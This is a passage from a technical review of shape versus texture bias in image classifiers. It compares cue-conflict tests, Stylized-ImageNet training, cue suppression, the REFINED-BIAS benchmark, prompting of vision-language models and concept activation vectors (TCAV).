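The formula leaves out the many answers that match neither cue. In a ResNet-50 that Hermann and colleagues trained, 11.7% of answers matched the shape and 48.4% matched the texture, which gives a shape bias of 19.5%. The remaining 39.9% matched neither. Several papers criticise the benchmark's design. In one of them, *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) give the example of a network that identifies the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2%. Its shape bias is 80%, the same as that of a network that identifies the shape in 80% and the texture in 20%.

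A network's shape bias can therefore rise because the network gets worse at recognising textures, even if it gets no better at recognising shapes. Small differences in shape bias between networks also mean little, because the standard ResNet-50s in these two studies scored between 19.5% and 23.2%, depending on the version and the training run.

### Training without useful textures

Geirhos and colleagues built Stylized-ImageNet to find out whether the texture bias came from the network's design or its training data. They gave every ImageNet photograph the style of a painting picked at random from a collection of 79,434. The object's outline mostly survives, but its surface has the brushwork and colours of an unrelated painting, so texture no longer predicts the class. They used a different, faster style transfer method from the one behind the cue-conflict images, so that a network couldn't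 do well on those images just by adapting to one technique.

Training on Stylized-ImageNet raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 81%. The architecture was the same in both cases, so convolution does not force a network to rely on texture. Texture works as a shortcut in ordinary photographs because it predicts the object's class.

BagNets show how well a network can classify images from small patches alone. A BagNet is a modified ResNet-50 in which each response depends only on one square of the image, at most 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide depending on the version. The largest square covers about 2% of a 224 by 224 pixel image. The network combines evidence from these squares but cannot learn how distant parts of an object fit together. The table gives top-5 accuracy, the percentage of images whose correct class is among the network's five highest-scoring classes.

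| Network | Trained and tested on ImageNet | Trained and tested on Stylized-ImageNet | Trained on ImageNet, tested on Stylized-ImageNet | Trained on Stylized-ImageNet, tested on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.9 | 79.0 | 16.4 | 82.6 |
| BagNet, 33 pixels | 86.4 | 48.9 | 4.2 | 53.0 |
| BagNet, 17 pixels | 80.3 | 29.3 | 2.5 | 32.6 |
| BagNet, 9 pixels | 70.0 | 10.0 | 1.4 | 10.9 |

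A network limited to 9-pixel squares reaches 70.0% on ImageNet, so very little information about overall shape is needed to score well there. On the stylized images it reaches only 10.0%. That is still well above the 0.5% expected from guessing, and the BagNet with 33-pixel squares gets almost half of the stylized images right, so stylizing doesn't remove all local evidence. Some of what counts as shape in this experiment may therefore be short pieces of contour.

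In the last two columns, a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary photographs mostly fails on stylized ones, but one trained on stylized images does fairly well on photographs. Its top-1 accuracy on ImageNet, which counts only the highest-scoring class, is 60.2%, compared with 76.1% for the network trained on photographs. Training on both datasets and then fine-tuning on ImageNet raised top-1 accuracy to 76.7%. The team also reported greater robustness to many image distortions, though whether shape bias is the cause is disputed.

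### Cropping, training goals and network design

To find the source of the texture bias, Hermann and colleagues first trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 directly on images with conflicting cues, using either the shape or the texture as the label. One set was Navon figures, large letters made of many copies of a small letter, in which the two cues differ only in scale. On these figures, both networks learned the large letter at least as accurately as the small one. Like the result with Stylized-ImageNet, this suggests that the texture bias comes mainly from training on ImageNet rather than from an inability to learn shape.

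One cause of texture bias is random cropping, a routine step in preparing training images. Developers usually cut a random rectangle out of each photograph, covering 8% to 100% of its area, and resize it to the full input size. A small crop of a cat may contain only part of its outline, but it still shows fur. Training with central crops instead raised shape bias from 19.5% to 28.4% in ResNet-50, from 28.2% to 37.5% in AlexNet, from 11.2% to 15.8% in VGG-16 and from 23.1% to 27.9% in Inception-ResNet v2. ImageNet accuracy fell in all four networks.

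Randomly distorting the colours of the training images, blurring them or adding noise also raised shape bias, while rotating them by quarter turns had almost no effect. The changes had a larger effect together. Combined with larger crops and longer training, they gave a shape bias of 62.2% without any paintings. The next table splits the ratio into its parts, as percentages, for five versions of ResNet-50.

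| Training | Shape answers | Texture answers | Neither | Shape bias | ImageNet top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random crops | 11.7 | 48.4 | 39.9 | 19.5 | 76.6 |
| Central crops | 16.3 | 41.1 | 42.6 | 28.4 | 70.7 |
| Random crops and noise | 17.2 | 38.8 | 44.0 | 30.7 | 75.6 |
| Larger crops, colour distortion, blur and noise, longer training | 38.3 | 23.3 | 38.4 | 62.2 | 71.1 |
| Predicting how an image has been rotated | 14.2 | 29.8 | 56.0 | 32.3 | 44.4 |

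In the fourth row, the share of shape answers more than tripled and the share matching neither cue barely changed, so this network got better at using shape. For the last row, Hermann and colleagues trained a network to detect how far an image had been turned (0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees), then retrained its final part to classify objects. Its shape bias was 32.3%, against 21.9% for a comparable network trained on labels throughout. But the comparison network gave almost as many shape answers, 13.5%, and far more texture answers, 48.2%, so nearly all of the apparent gain in shape bias came from fewer texture answers.

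Other training goals also had modest effects. SimCLR, which trains a network to give similar activations to altered copies of the same image, reached a shape bias of 37.0%. A network trained on labelled images with the same alterations reached 40.4%, so the alterations seem to matter more than the goal.

Network design also mattered less than the training images. Replacing every convolution in a ResNet-50 with attention to nearby positions lowered its shape bias from 23.2% to 20.2%. Three networks modelled on the primate visual system scored 14.9%, 20.3% and 36.7%. Across 16 networks trained with the same settings, those with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to have more shape bias, but the changes that raised shape bias most also lowered accuracy.

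Hermann and colleagues also checked whether texture-biased networks contain information about shape that they don't use. They froze ImageNet-trained networks and trained a linear classifier to identify the shape or the texture of cue-conflict images from the activations. From AlexNet's last convolutional layer, it identified the shape in 77.9% of images and the texture in 65.6%. From a late layer of ResNet-50, the figures were 66.2% and 80.9%. Shape was harder to identify from later layers.

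### Vision transformers and vision-language models

Later models have more shape bias than the networks of 2018. Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, summarise earlier findings that vision transformers rely more on shape than convolutional networks do, and that CLIP training raises shape bias further. They report a shape bias of about 60% for a large CLIP vision transformer. By their account, the only models to have reached human levels were image generators adapted for classification.

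It isn't clear how much of this is due to the transformer design. Hermann and colleagues found almost no effect from swapping convolution for attention, but their attention layers covered only nearby positions. A vision transformer can compare distant patches from the first layer. Vision transformers are also often trained on different data from older networks.

Gavrikov and colleagues mainly studied vision-language models, which connect an image encoder, often CLIP's, to a language model that answers questions. They showed each model the cue-conflict images and asked it to choose which of the 16 categories best described each one. Shape bias ranged from 47.9% for GPT-4V to 73.8% for a version of InstructBLIP. When the models wrote short descriptions instead, most scores were similar, although two small models fell below 40%. The models date from 2023 and early 2024, so the scores may not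 hold for later models.

These models' answers also matched one of the two cues more often. For InternVL-Chat 1.1, 89.3% of answers did so and the shape bias was 68.3%, so it chose the shape in about 61% of images, compared with 11.7% for the ResNet-50 above.

Gavrikov and colleagues conclude that combining vision with language changes which cues a model uses. Their comparison of eleven vision-language models with those models' image encoders gives only mixed support for a general shift towards shape. Shape bias was significantly higher than the encoder's in two models, significantly lower in two, and not significantly different in seven. Most of the shape bias seems to be present in the encoder already, though the language model can raise or lower it by several points.

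The language model also seems to resolve the conflict between shape and texture firmly. The three models whose probabilities could be examined gave almost all the probability to a single answer. In one of them, LLaVA-NeXT 7B, the shape and the texture were the two most likely answers in only 17.7% of cases.

### Changing the answer with a prompt

A user can ask a vision-language model to attend to one cue. Gavrikov and colleagues replaced the neutral question with "Identify the primary shape in the image" or the same request for texture. Asking for texture lowered shape bias in most models, but asking for shape often changed little. Synonyms for "shape" and "texture" also had some effect, so the models weren't responding only to those exact words.

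A language model then wrote new prompts, using the accuracy and shape bias of earlier attempts as feedback. In InternVL-Chat 1.1, the best prompts lowered shape bias from 68.3% to 49% or raised it to 72%, with little change in accuracy. The shift towards texture was therefore much larger than the shift towards shape. Because the search used the test images, the prompts may not work as well on new ones.

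People responded similarly. Gavrikov and colleagues estimate that, in the original experiment, instructions to ignore the shape lowered people's shape bias from 96% to about 70%. So a model's shape bias depends partly on the question, and a score from one prompt doesn't describe everything its encoder can detect.

### Learning what images look like

Image generators may score high because learning to model images, and not only to label them, leads a network to use shape. But generators usually also differ from classifiers in size, design and training data. Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) kept those factors fixed in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* by using joint energy-based models, in which one network both models and labels images.

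The method uses a freedom that ordinary classifiers leave open. Adding the same number to all of an image's logits $z_k$ doesn't change the softmax probabilities, so the overall size of the logits is available for another purpose. A joint model uses it to express how probable the image itself is:

$$p(x) = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_k e^{z_k(x)},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities over all possible images add up to 1. Training then maximises

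$$\alpha\, r\, \mathcal{L}_G + (1 - \alpha)\, \mathcal{L}_D.$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_D$ is the average log-probability of the correct label, $\mathcal{L}_G$ is the average log-probability of the image, and $r$ keeps the two terms' influence on the weights comparable. At $\alpha = 0$ the network is an ordinary classifier, and at $\alpha = 1$ it learns only to model images.

Shape bias rose steadily with $\alpha$, reaching nearly 70% in the best mixed networks. Chang Ortega and colleagues regard the score at $\alpha = 1$ as unreliable because that network never learned to classify. They suggest that a classifier can lower its loss using local textures alone, whereas a model of whole images has to capture how their parts fit together. They also altered the cue-conflict images step by step to make them more probable under each network. This increased shape bias in networks with $\alpha$ of 0.3 or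 more and had almost no effect at $\alpha = 0$.

The comparison is better controlled than earlier ones. Still, learning to model images may work partly by making a network less sensitive to fine detail, which is a simpler mechanism than a grasp of overall form. The team cites a 2026 study by Wolff and colleagues in which removing fine detail from the input of ordinary classifiers partly reproduced the advantage of generative models. Blurring the training images also raised shape bias in Hermann and colleagues' experiments.

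### A change to pooling without retraining

Sawada, Iwata and Okuda (2026), in *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation*, tried to increase shape bias in an already trained network. Max-pooling layers keep only the largest response in each small window. They spaced out the positions in each window to cover a larger area, froze all the convolutional filters, and trained only the final layer on each new dataset.

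Accuracy rose by 1.7 points on traffic signs and 0.5 points on silhouettes. It fell by 0.9 points on sketches, 1.6 on anime faces, 3.7 on textures and 12.8 on dog breeds. Sawada and colleagues interpret this pattern as a shift from texture to shape, but they did not test the network on cue-conflict images. The drop in accuracy on sketches counts against their interpretation, because the team's measure placed sketches as the most shape-dominated of the six datasets.

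A network trained on ImageNet with widely spaced convolutional filters did better, gaining 3.1 points on sketches and 2.1 on silhouettes, though it lost 26.5 on dog breeds. Its filters had adapted to the wider spacing during training, whereas the frozen filters in the network with altered pooling receive responses unlike those they were trained on. This mismatch could lower accuracy whether or not the network relies more on shape.

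## Removing one cue at a time

Cue-conflict images show which cue a network follows when shape and texture point to different classes. In ordinary photographs the two nearly always agree, so a network that follows texture in a conflict may still be able to recognise a normal cat without it. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, instead used cue suppression, weakening one cue at a time and measuring how much accuracy fell. They concluded that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet depend mainly on local shape, such as the contours of an object's parts, rather than texture.

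### Objections to cue conflict

Some of their objections concern the images. Style transfer carries over colours and pieces of contour along with the texture, so a network that answers "chair" for a boat in chair texture may be responding to parts of chairs. It also spreads the texture over the background, so the texture covers more pixels than the shape, and networks tend to rely on whichever cue covers more. The networks' texture bias was weaker in the control experiment with textured silhouettes, which fits this objection.

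In the original experiment by Geirhos and colleagues, human participants answered by clicking on icons that were mostly silhouettes, which may have biased them towards choosing by shape when they were unsure. The test also leaves out colour, and it only works for everyday objects with a recognisable shape and texture, so researchers can't apply it to tissue scans or satellite images.

These flaws could raise or lower every network's score, but they don't explain why, on the same images, a ResNet-50 scores 22% after one kind of training and 81% after another.

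### Preference, reliance and sensitivity

Burgert and colleagues distinguish preference from reliance. A network's preference is the cue it follows when cues conflict. Its reliance on a cue is the accuracy it loses on ordinary images when that cue is weakened. Kim and colleagues measure a third quantity, sensitivity, which is how well a network identifies a class from one cue alone.

Suppose a network computes its evidence for the correct class as $2t + s$, where $t$ is the texture cue and $s$ is the shape cue. Each cue is +1 if it points to the correct class, −1 if it points to a wrong one and 0 if it is missing. The network answers correctly when the sum is positive.

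- On an ordinary image the sum is 3.
- Without texture it is 1, and without shape it is 2, so the answer stays correct either way.
- If the shape is right and the texture is wrong, the sum is −1, and the network follows the texture.

This network relies on neither cue, is fully sensitive to both and always prefers texture. Suppressing a cue can therefore fail to reveal a shortcut when the network can classify the image from another cue. A cow and camel classifier built this way, with background in place of texture, would recognise a cow on a blank background but label a cow on sand a camel.

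### How the suppression test works

To weaken shape cues, Burgert and colleagues cut each image into a grid and shuffled the pieces. A 3 × 3 grid, with pieces about 75 pixels wide, breaks up the outline but leaves many parts whole, so they treat the resulting drop in performance as a measure of reliance on global shape. A 6 × 6 grid, with pieces about 37 pixels wide, also breaks up the parts, so they treat that drop as a measure of reliance on local shape. To remove colour, they converted the images to greyscale.

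To weaken texture, they used a bilateral filter, which replaces the colour $x_p$ of each pixel with a weighted average over nearby pixels $q$:

$$\hat{x}_p = \frac{1}{W_p} \sum_q e^{-\lVert p-q \rVert^2 / 2\sigma_s^2}\; e^{-\lVert x_p - x_q \rVert^2 / 2\sigma_c^2}\; x_q,$$

where $W_p$ makes the weights add up to 1, and $\sigma_s$ and $\sigma_c$ set how quickly the weights fall with distance and with difference in colour. Pixels of similar colour count most, so the filter smooths fur or bark but mixes little across a strong edge.

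The test used 800 ImageNet photographs, 50 for each of 16 broad categories. Most were those that a pretrained ResNet-50 had classified most confidently. Twenty people each saw one version of every image for 200 milliseconds, then clicked a written class name or a "not clear" button. The score is retained accuracy, which is the accuracy on altered images divided by the accuracy on the originals. The table gives it for people and most of the networks.

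| | Global shape weakened | Local shape weakened | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.965 | 0.763 | 0.979 | 0.999 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 0.832 | 0.276 | 0.795 | 0.924 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 0.943 | 0.618 | 0.867 | 0.948 |
| MobileNetV3 | 0.795 | 0.217 | 0.761 | 0.859 |
| EfficientNet | 0.870 | 0.240 | 0.892 | 0.987 |
| ConvMixer | 0.920 | 0.437 | 0.815 | 0.891 |
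| ConvNeXtV2 | 0.949 | 0.647 | 0.925 | 0.969 |
| Vision transformer | 0.930 | 0.636 | 0.921 | 0.977 |
| Swin transformer | 0.924 | 0.713 | 0.906 | 0.941 |
| CLIP vision transformer | 0.959 | 0.758 | 0.949 | 0.984 |

The ResNet-50 with basic training lost about 20% of its accuracy when the team weakened texture and 72% when they weakened local shape. Weakening local shape also reduced accuracy the most for people and for every other network. With modern training, which uses longer schedules and more varied alterations of the images, the same architecture kept more than twice as much of its accuracy when local shape was weakened. The vision transformer did about as well as this better-trained ResNet-50, which suggests that the transformer design contributes little. CLIP's results were the closest to people's.

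The gap between people and the best networks is probably smaller than it appears in the table. The team counted a network's answer as correct only if its probability exceeded 0.5, and no such threshold applied to people. When the team counted the most probable class instead, ConvNeXtV2 retained 0.748 without local shape, almost the same as people. The ResNet-50 with basic training still retained only 0.361.

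Retained accuracy also depends on how well a network can classify what remains of the image. People kept 0.763 of their accuracy after the 6 × 6 shuffle, but they are unlikely to use local shape less than a ResNet-50 does. Some networks may have been trained on similar images. CutMix, a common training method, pastes a rectangle from one image into another, which creates artificial edges like those in a shuffled picture. According to the training settings listed by Burgert and colleagues, four of their eight convolutional networks used it. Those four retained between 0.437 and 0.647 of their accuracy without local shape, and the other four retained between 0.217 and 0.423. The networks differ in other ways too, but training on images with pasted edges could explain part of the improvement.

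The choice of photographs also matters. Across all 1,000 ImageNet classes, average retained accuracy was 0.62 with weakened texture and 0.24 with weakened local shape. The loss from filtering is nearly twice as large as on the 800 selected images, probably because texture helps to distinguish similar classes, such as two breeds of dog, and confusing these does not count as an error under the 16 broad categories. Local shape still mattered more than texture in 88% of the classes. Zebras, corn and spider's webs were among the classes that depended unusually little on local shape.

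### Whether the cues were weakened equally

A larger drop in accuracy doesn't necessarily mean that a classifier relies more on the removed cue, because some operations destroy more of their cue than others. Burgert and colleagues checked their operations with two scores, each scaled to 1 for the original image. The texture score averages local variance, which measures contrast within small windows, with the share of the image's energy in fine detail. The shape score averages two measures of how well the altered image's edges match those of the original.

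| Operation | Texture score | Shape score |
|---|---|---|
| Bilateral filter | 0.521 | 0.796 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.349 | 0.662 |
| 6 × 6 shuffle | 1.000 | 0.176 |
| 6 × 6 grid, pieces rotated in place | 1.000 | 0.293 |

By these scores, the filter left about half of the texture and the 6 × 6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. A crude correction divides each loss of accuracy by the share of the cue removed. For the ResNet-50 with basic training, this gives $0.205 / 0.479 \approx 0.43$ for texture and $0.724 / 0.824 \approx 0.88$ for local shape. If accuracy fell in proportion to the scores and the two scores were comparable, local shape would still matter about twice as much as texture, but there is no good reason to assume either.

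The shape score is especially hard to interpret because it compares edges position by position. When Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) shifted an image sideways by five pixels in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, its shape score fell sharply, although the object was just as recognisable. Likewise, a shuffled piece that contains an intact wheel or ear can score close to zero because it has moved.

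Shuffling also adds edges where the pieces meet. To measure their effect, Burgert and colleagues copied two-pixel-wide seams from a shuffled image onto the unshuffled original. With an 8 × 8 grid, the seams alone reduced the retained accuracy of the ResNet-50 with basic training to 0.540, and full shuffling reduced it to 0.069. For the ResNet-50 with modern training and a 4 × 4 grid, retained accuracy was 0.870 with the seams alone and 0.837 with full shuffling, so the seams account for most of that loss. The seams also interrupt some real contours, but artificial edges clearly cause a substantial part of the loss attributed to shape.

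Jiang and colleagues tried to compare the two cues at equal levels of damage. They described each image with handcrafted measurements of detail at several scales in 21 regions, without using a neural network. They then found the directions that best separated the 16 categories in the original images. Along those directions, they divided the scatter between categories, $S_B$, by the scatter within them, $S_W$, and defined the damage done by an operation as

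$$\text{SDI} = 1 - \frac{(S_B / S_W)_{\text{altered}}}{(S_B / S_W)_{\text{original}}}.$$

This Semantic Degradation Index is 0 when the categories remain as separable as before. Jiang and colleagues weakened texture with Gaussian blur and shape with grid distortion, which bends an image smoothly instead of cutting it up. At equal values of the index, all five convolutional networks lost more accuracy from blur than from distortion, the reverse of what Burgert and colleagues had found. Jiang and colleagues take this as evidence that the networks rely more on texture.

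That conclusion is also open to doubt, because blur weakens contours too. By the scores in the table above, it removes about a third of the shape information, which may explain some of the loss. The index may also be unreliable, because the team used the same 800 images to choose its directions, with up to 512 components, and to measure separability. This probably makes the original categories look better separated than they are, so even harmless changes could look like damage.

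The choice of operation may matter more than the matching. At one setting, grid distortion left average shape scores of about 0.12, lower than the 0.18 after shuffling. Yet Jiang and colleagues' ResNet-50 retained 72% of its accuracy after grid distortion, while Burgert and colleagues' ResNet-50 retained 28% after shuffling. The teams' networks and scoring rules may differ, but a gap this large suggests that bending an image and cutting it apart are quite different tests of "shape".

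### Where local shape ends and texture begins

The dispute is partly about definitions. Geirhos and colleagues count a picture packed with bottles as a texture, even though it contains small shapes. Burgert and colleagues define texture as repetitive patterns and fine surface detail, and count the contours of parts as local shape. A bottle neck repeated across a picture could therefore be texture under the first definition and local shape under the second. Burgert and colleagues suggest that networks in the cue-conflict experiment may have been relying on local shapes.

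The 6 × 6 shuffle can't separate the two, because it also breaks up any texture whose pattern is wider than a piece. BagNets, which see only small squares of an image, show how much pattern size matters. A 9-pixel square fits inside a 37-pixel piece in 29 × 29 positions out of roughly 37 × 37, so about 61% of them would survive shuffling. For 33-pixel squares the figure is about 2%. A network that used only 33-pixel squares could not use an object's outline, but shuffling would damage nearly all of its evidence. The ResNet-50's large loss therefore suggests that it uses patterns wider than a few pixels, though these could be pieces of contour or coarse textures.

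Both teams' results imply that an ordinary ResNet-50 depends little on an object's overall arrangement, as it retained 0.832 of its accuracy after the 3 × 3 shuffle. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) tested directly whether networks can recognise objects by their arrangement. They used an image generator to make sets of 16 square patches that form one object in one arrangement and a different object in another, such as a wolf and an elephant. Because both pictures contain the same patches, only the arrangement distinguishes them. A network scores a point only if it recognises both pictures, and guessing among the nine categories would succeed about 1.2% of the time.

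Among 86 models, a vision transformer trained on labels scored 23.6%, while one trained on images and captions scored 77.8%, despite nearly equal ImageNet accuracy. BagNets scored close to chance. Training on stylized images clearly raised shape bias but had little or no effect on this score. A network can therefore gain shape bias without getting better at recognising how parts fit together, perhaps by using short contours more. The generated pictures look like paintings, so some low scores may also reflect an unfamiliar style.

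### Photographs, medical images and satellite images

Since suppression needs no conflicting images, Burgert and colleagues could apply it to other kinds of picture. They trained ResNet-50s on five datasets each of photographs, medical images and remote-sensing images, which show the ground from above. To compare datasets with different numbers of classes, they rescaled accuracy so that guessing gave 0 and the unaltered images gave 1:

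$$\frac{A_{\text{altered}} - A_{\text{guess}}}{A_{\text{original}} - A_{\text{guess}}}.$$

On photographs, shuffling lowered accuracy the most, while filtering and greyscale conversion had little effect. Results varied more across the medical datasets. Greyscale conversion caused a large drop on most of them, though not on chest X-rays, which are already grey. Filtering caused moderate drops on tissue and blood-cell images but had little effect on images of retinas and skin. On remote-sensing images, filtering lowered accuracy substantially on all five datasets, greyscale conversion also lowered it noticeably, and shuffling had less effect than it did on photographs.

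These differences are easier to interpret than a comparison of shape with texture within one network, because each operation stays the same across image types. They also make sense given the classes, since fields and residential areas differ more in surface pattern than in outline, and stains and skin lesions differ in colour. Colour or texture may therefore be a core feature in these domains, and the test cannot distinguish a core feature from a shortcut. The test also covers only the cues that the experimenters chose to weaken. None of the three operations targets gradual changes in brightness, the cue that Şirin and colleagues found in networks trained on texture-driven images.

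The contrast between domains comes partly from pretraining. Most of the photograph networks had first trained on ImageNet, while the medical and remote-sensing networks started from scratch. When the team pretrained the remote-sensing networks on ImageNet, the damage from weakening texture or colour fell by up to 20%, and the damage from weakening shape rose by up to 7%. Photograph networks trained from scratch were also more sensitive to the loss of colour and texture than pretrained ones.

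### Testing each cue alone

Kim and colleagues try to solve the problems of cue conflict with a new benchmark, REFINED-BIAS, in which each image contains only one cue. They define shape as geometric structure that doesn't repeat, and texture as a pattern that repeats within patches of different sizes. The benchmark's 6,000 images cover ten classes that people recognise mainly by shape, such as hourglasses, and ten recognised mainly by texture, such as strawberries and brain coral.

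The team makes a shape image by cutting the object out of its background, blurring its interior and drawing the remaining contours as white lines on black. They make a texture image by rearranging patches from inside the object, where no outline is visible. They inspect the images by hand, although their main findings hold without this step.

The benchmark scores a network by the rank it gives the correct class among all the labels it was trained on. Let $r_i$ be that rank for image $i$, with 1 for the top answer. Sensitivity is the average reciprocal rank over the $N$ images of one cue:

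$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{1}{r_i}.$$

A correct label contributes 1 to sensitivity if the network ranks it first, 0.5 if second and 0.01 if hundredth. Texture preference is texture sensitivity divided by the sum of the two sensitivities. A network that identifies 80% of shapes and 20% of textures has the same shape bias as a much weaker one with the same ratio, but their separate sensitivities show the difference. The stronger network's sensitivities must be at least 0.80 and 0.20, because each correct label ranked first counts as 1.

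The usual cue-conflict score considers only 16 categories, so a network whose top answer is "rabbit" can get credit for "cat" if "rabbit" is not one of them. When Kim and colleagues counted answers over all the labels, ImageNet-trained convolutional networks identified the shape in 4% of cue-conflict images and the texture in 21%. On REFINED-BIAS, the networks identified 46% of shapes and 63% of textures.

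People also found the new images clearer. Fleiss' kappa measures agreement among raters, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. REFINED-BIAS had 66 raters and the cue-conflict images had 22.

| | Agreement on shape | Agreement on texture | Accuracy on shape | Accuracy on texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REFINED-BIAS | 0.98 | 0.80 | 99% | 87% |
| Cue conflict | 0.73 | 0.29 | 78% | 42% |

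People named the texture of fewer than half of the cue-conflict images even though they had seen examples of every class beforehand. This makes it more likely that people's 96% shape bias is partly due to unrecognisable textures.

An ordinary ResNet-50 had a texture preference of 0.49 on REFINED-BIAS, against 0.77 under cue conflict. (The sensitivities Kim and colleagues list for it give 0.50.) It therefore recognises the shape and texture images about equally well. This is compatible with the cue-conflict result, because the REFINED-BIAS images never make the two cues disagree. As the $2t + s$ example shows, a network can recognise both cues equally well and still follow texture whenever they disagree. The shape and texture images also come from different classes, so an even score means that the network recognises shapes such as the outline of an hourglass about as well as textures such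 as the surface of a strawberry.

The new measure is more useful for comparing networks. All the networks in the next table except BagNet are ResNet-50s, and the last column uses the usual 16 categories.

| Network | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity | Shape bias under cue conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet, 9 pixels | 0.05 | 0.72 | 7% |
| Ordinary training | 0.56 | 0.57 | 22% |
| Stylized and ordinary images | 0.73 | 0.51 | 37% |
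| Mixed and partly erased images | 0.85 | 0.68 | 20% |
| Strong adversarial training | 0.43 | 0.50 | 74% |

Adversarial training, which uses images with tiny changes designed to cause mistakes, more than tripled shape bias but reduced sensitivity to both cues. Training on mixed and partly erased images raised both sensitivities but slightly reduced shape bias. Doshi and colleagues also found that adversarial training raised shape bias without improving their score for whole arrangements. Cue-conflict results are therefore a poor guide to whether a network has become better at using shape.

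Kim and colleagues partly validated REFINED-BIAS by checking that its scores moved as they expected, for instance towards shape after training on stylized images. The check therefore relies on those expectations being correct. The results also depend on the choice of classes. With classes that lacked a distinctive shape or texture, the expected shift towards shape was no longer statistically significant for any of the four kinds of training that should have produced it.

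They also criticise the suppression test for not fully accounting for low-level texture and for using a ratio. The first criticism is fair, since the filter leaves about half of the texture score. The ratio is less of a problem, because Burgert and colleagues divide by each network's accuracy on the original images, which was between 0.856 and 0.954 for all twelve networks. The comparison of training methods raises a more serious objection, because the suppression test indicated a shift towards texture in networks trained to use shape. Perhaps training on altered images made those networks better at classifying shuffled images, so they appeared to rely less on shape.

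### Where the three methods agree

Cue conflict, suppression and REFINED-BIAS all show that a ResNet-50's use of shape depends heavily on its training. They also show that an ordinary ResNet-50 uses texture to some extent, since it often classifies by texture when texture and shape conflict, weakening texture lowers its accuracy, and it can recognise many classes from texture alone.

The methods also give similar results for CLIP models, which use shape more than an ordinary ResNet-50 does. When cues were suppressed, CLIP's retained accuracies were the closest to people's, and on REFINED-BIAS all three CLIP-type models that Kim and colleagues tested preferred shape. Two of those three showed no clear preference in the team's own cue-conflict test, but their shape bias was still well above the ordinary ResNet-50's 22%.

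## Concept directions learned from example images

Swapping backgrounds, shuffling pieces and smoothing surfaces all change the image, and each new cue needs its own kind of edit. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) proposed testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), which probes the classifier's internal activations without changing the image. A user defines a concept such as "striped" with example images, and TCAV estimates whether slightly increasing that concept in the activations would raise the logit of a class such as "zebra".

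### From images to a direction

A concept activation vector, or CAV, is a direction in a layer's activation space that stands for a named concept. To find one for "striped", the user collects photographs of striped things and a second set of random photographs. Neither set has to come from the classifier's training data, and "striped" doesn't have to be one of its classes. The user runs both sets through the network and records each image's activation $a$ at a chosen layer.

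The next step is to train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. Training picks a vector $v$ and a number $b$ so that $v \cdot a + b$ is positive for striped images and negative for random ones. The points where this sum is zero form a flat boundary, and $v$ is perpendicular to it. Scaled to length 1, $v$ is the CAV. Moving an activation a distance $\epsilon$ along $v$ raises the sum by $\epsilon$, while moving it parallel to the boundary leaves the sum unchanged. The CAV is therefore the direction in which an activation becomes "more striped" fastest, as measured by this linear classifier.

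A simpler recipe subtracts one average from another. Suppose a layer produces only two numbers, and the average activation is (4, 5) for striped images and (1, 1) for random ones. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so the CAV is

$$v = \frac{(3, 4)}{5} = (0.6,\ 0.8).$$

Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, found that the different methods of computing a concept activation vector (CAV) give similar directions. They recommend subtracting averages when a stable CAV matters most, because this method's results varied least for a given amount of computing.

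Real layers are far larger than this. A convolutional layer with 14 × 14 positions and 512 filters produces 100,352 numbers per image, which the user joins into one vector. With so many numbers and only a few hundred images, a linear classifier can separate almost any two sets perfectly, including two sets of random photographs. Its accuracy is therefore meaningful only when measured on images it did not train on. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, put the typical accuracy at 80% to 95%.

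### Encoded in which layer

Kim and colleagues used this held-out accuracy to estimate where in a network each concept becomes available. Accuracy was high in every layer for colours, but rose towards the later layers for objects and people. This fits the usual account that networks build complex patterns out of simple ones.

An accurate concept activation vector (CAV) for colour is weak evidence that a network relies on colour, because Hermann and Lampinen could recover colour even from untrained networks. An accurate CAV shows that a layer encodes a concept, but it takes a separate measurement to show whether the class score depends on that concept.

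Accuracy also doesn't guarantee that the direction represents the concept it is named after. To check this, Kim and colleagues sorted images by their cosine similarity to a CAV. When they sorted pictures of stripes by a CAV made from photographs of chief executives, the top three were pinstripes, presumably because the executives in the photographs wore suits. A CAV can pick up something that only appears alongside the concept in its example images.

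### From a direction to a score

To measure use, the team computed how fast the logit $z_k$ of class $k$ changes as the activation moves along the CAV. This is the directional derivative, which they call conceptual sensitivity:

$$S_k(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{z_k(a + \epsilon v) - z_k(a)}{\epsilon} = \nabla z_k(a) \cdot v.$$

The gradient $\nabla z_k(a)$ gives how strongly the logit responds to each number in the activation. A saliency map uses the same kind of derivative, but with respect to single pixels, so it cannot measure the logit's response to a concept that the user chooses.

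Sensitivity belongs to one image. The TCAV score summarises a class as the share of its images $X_k$ with positive sensitivity:

$$\text{TCAV}_k = \frac{|\{x \in X_k : S_k(x) > 0\}|}{|X_k|}.$$

The table works this out for four zebra images and the CAV (0.6, 0.8).

| Image | Gradient of the zebra logit | Sensitivity | Positive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 0.6 | yes |
| 2 | (0, −1) | −0.8 | no |
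| 3 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7 | yes |
| 4 | (−1, 1) | −0.6 + 0.8 = 0.2 | yes |

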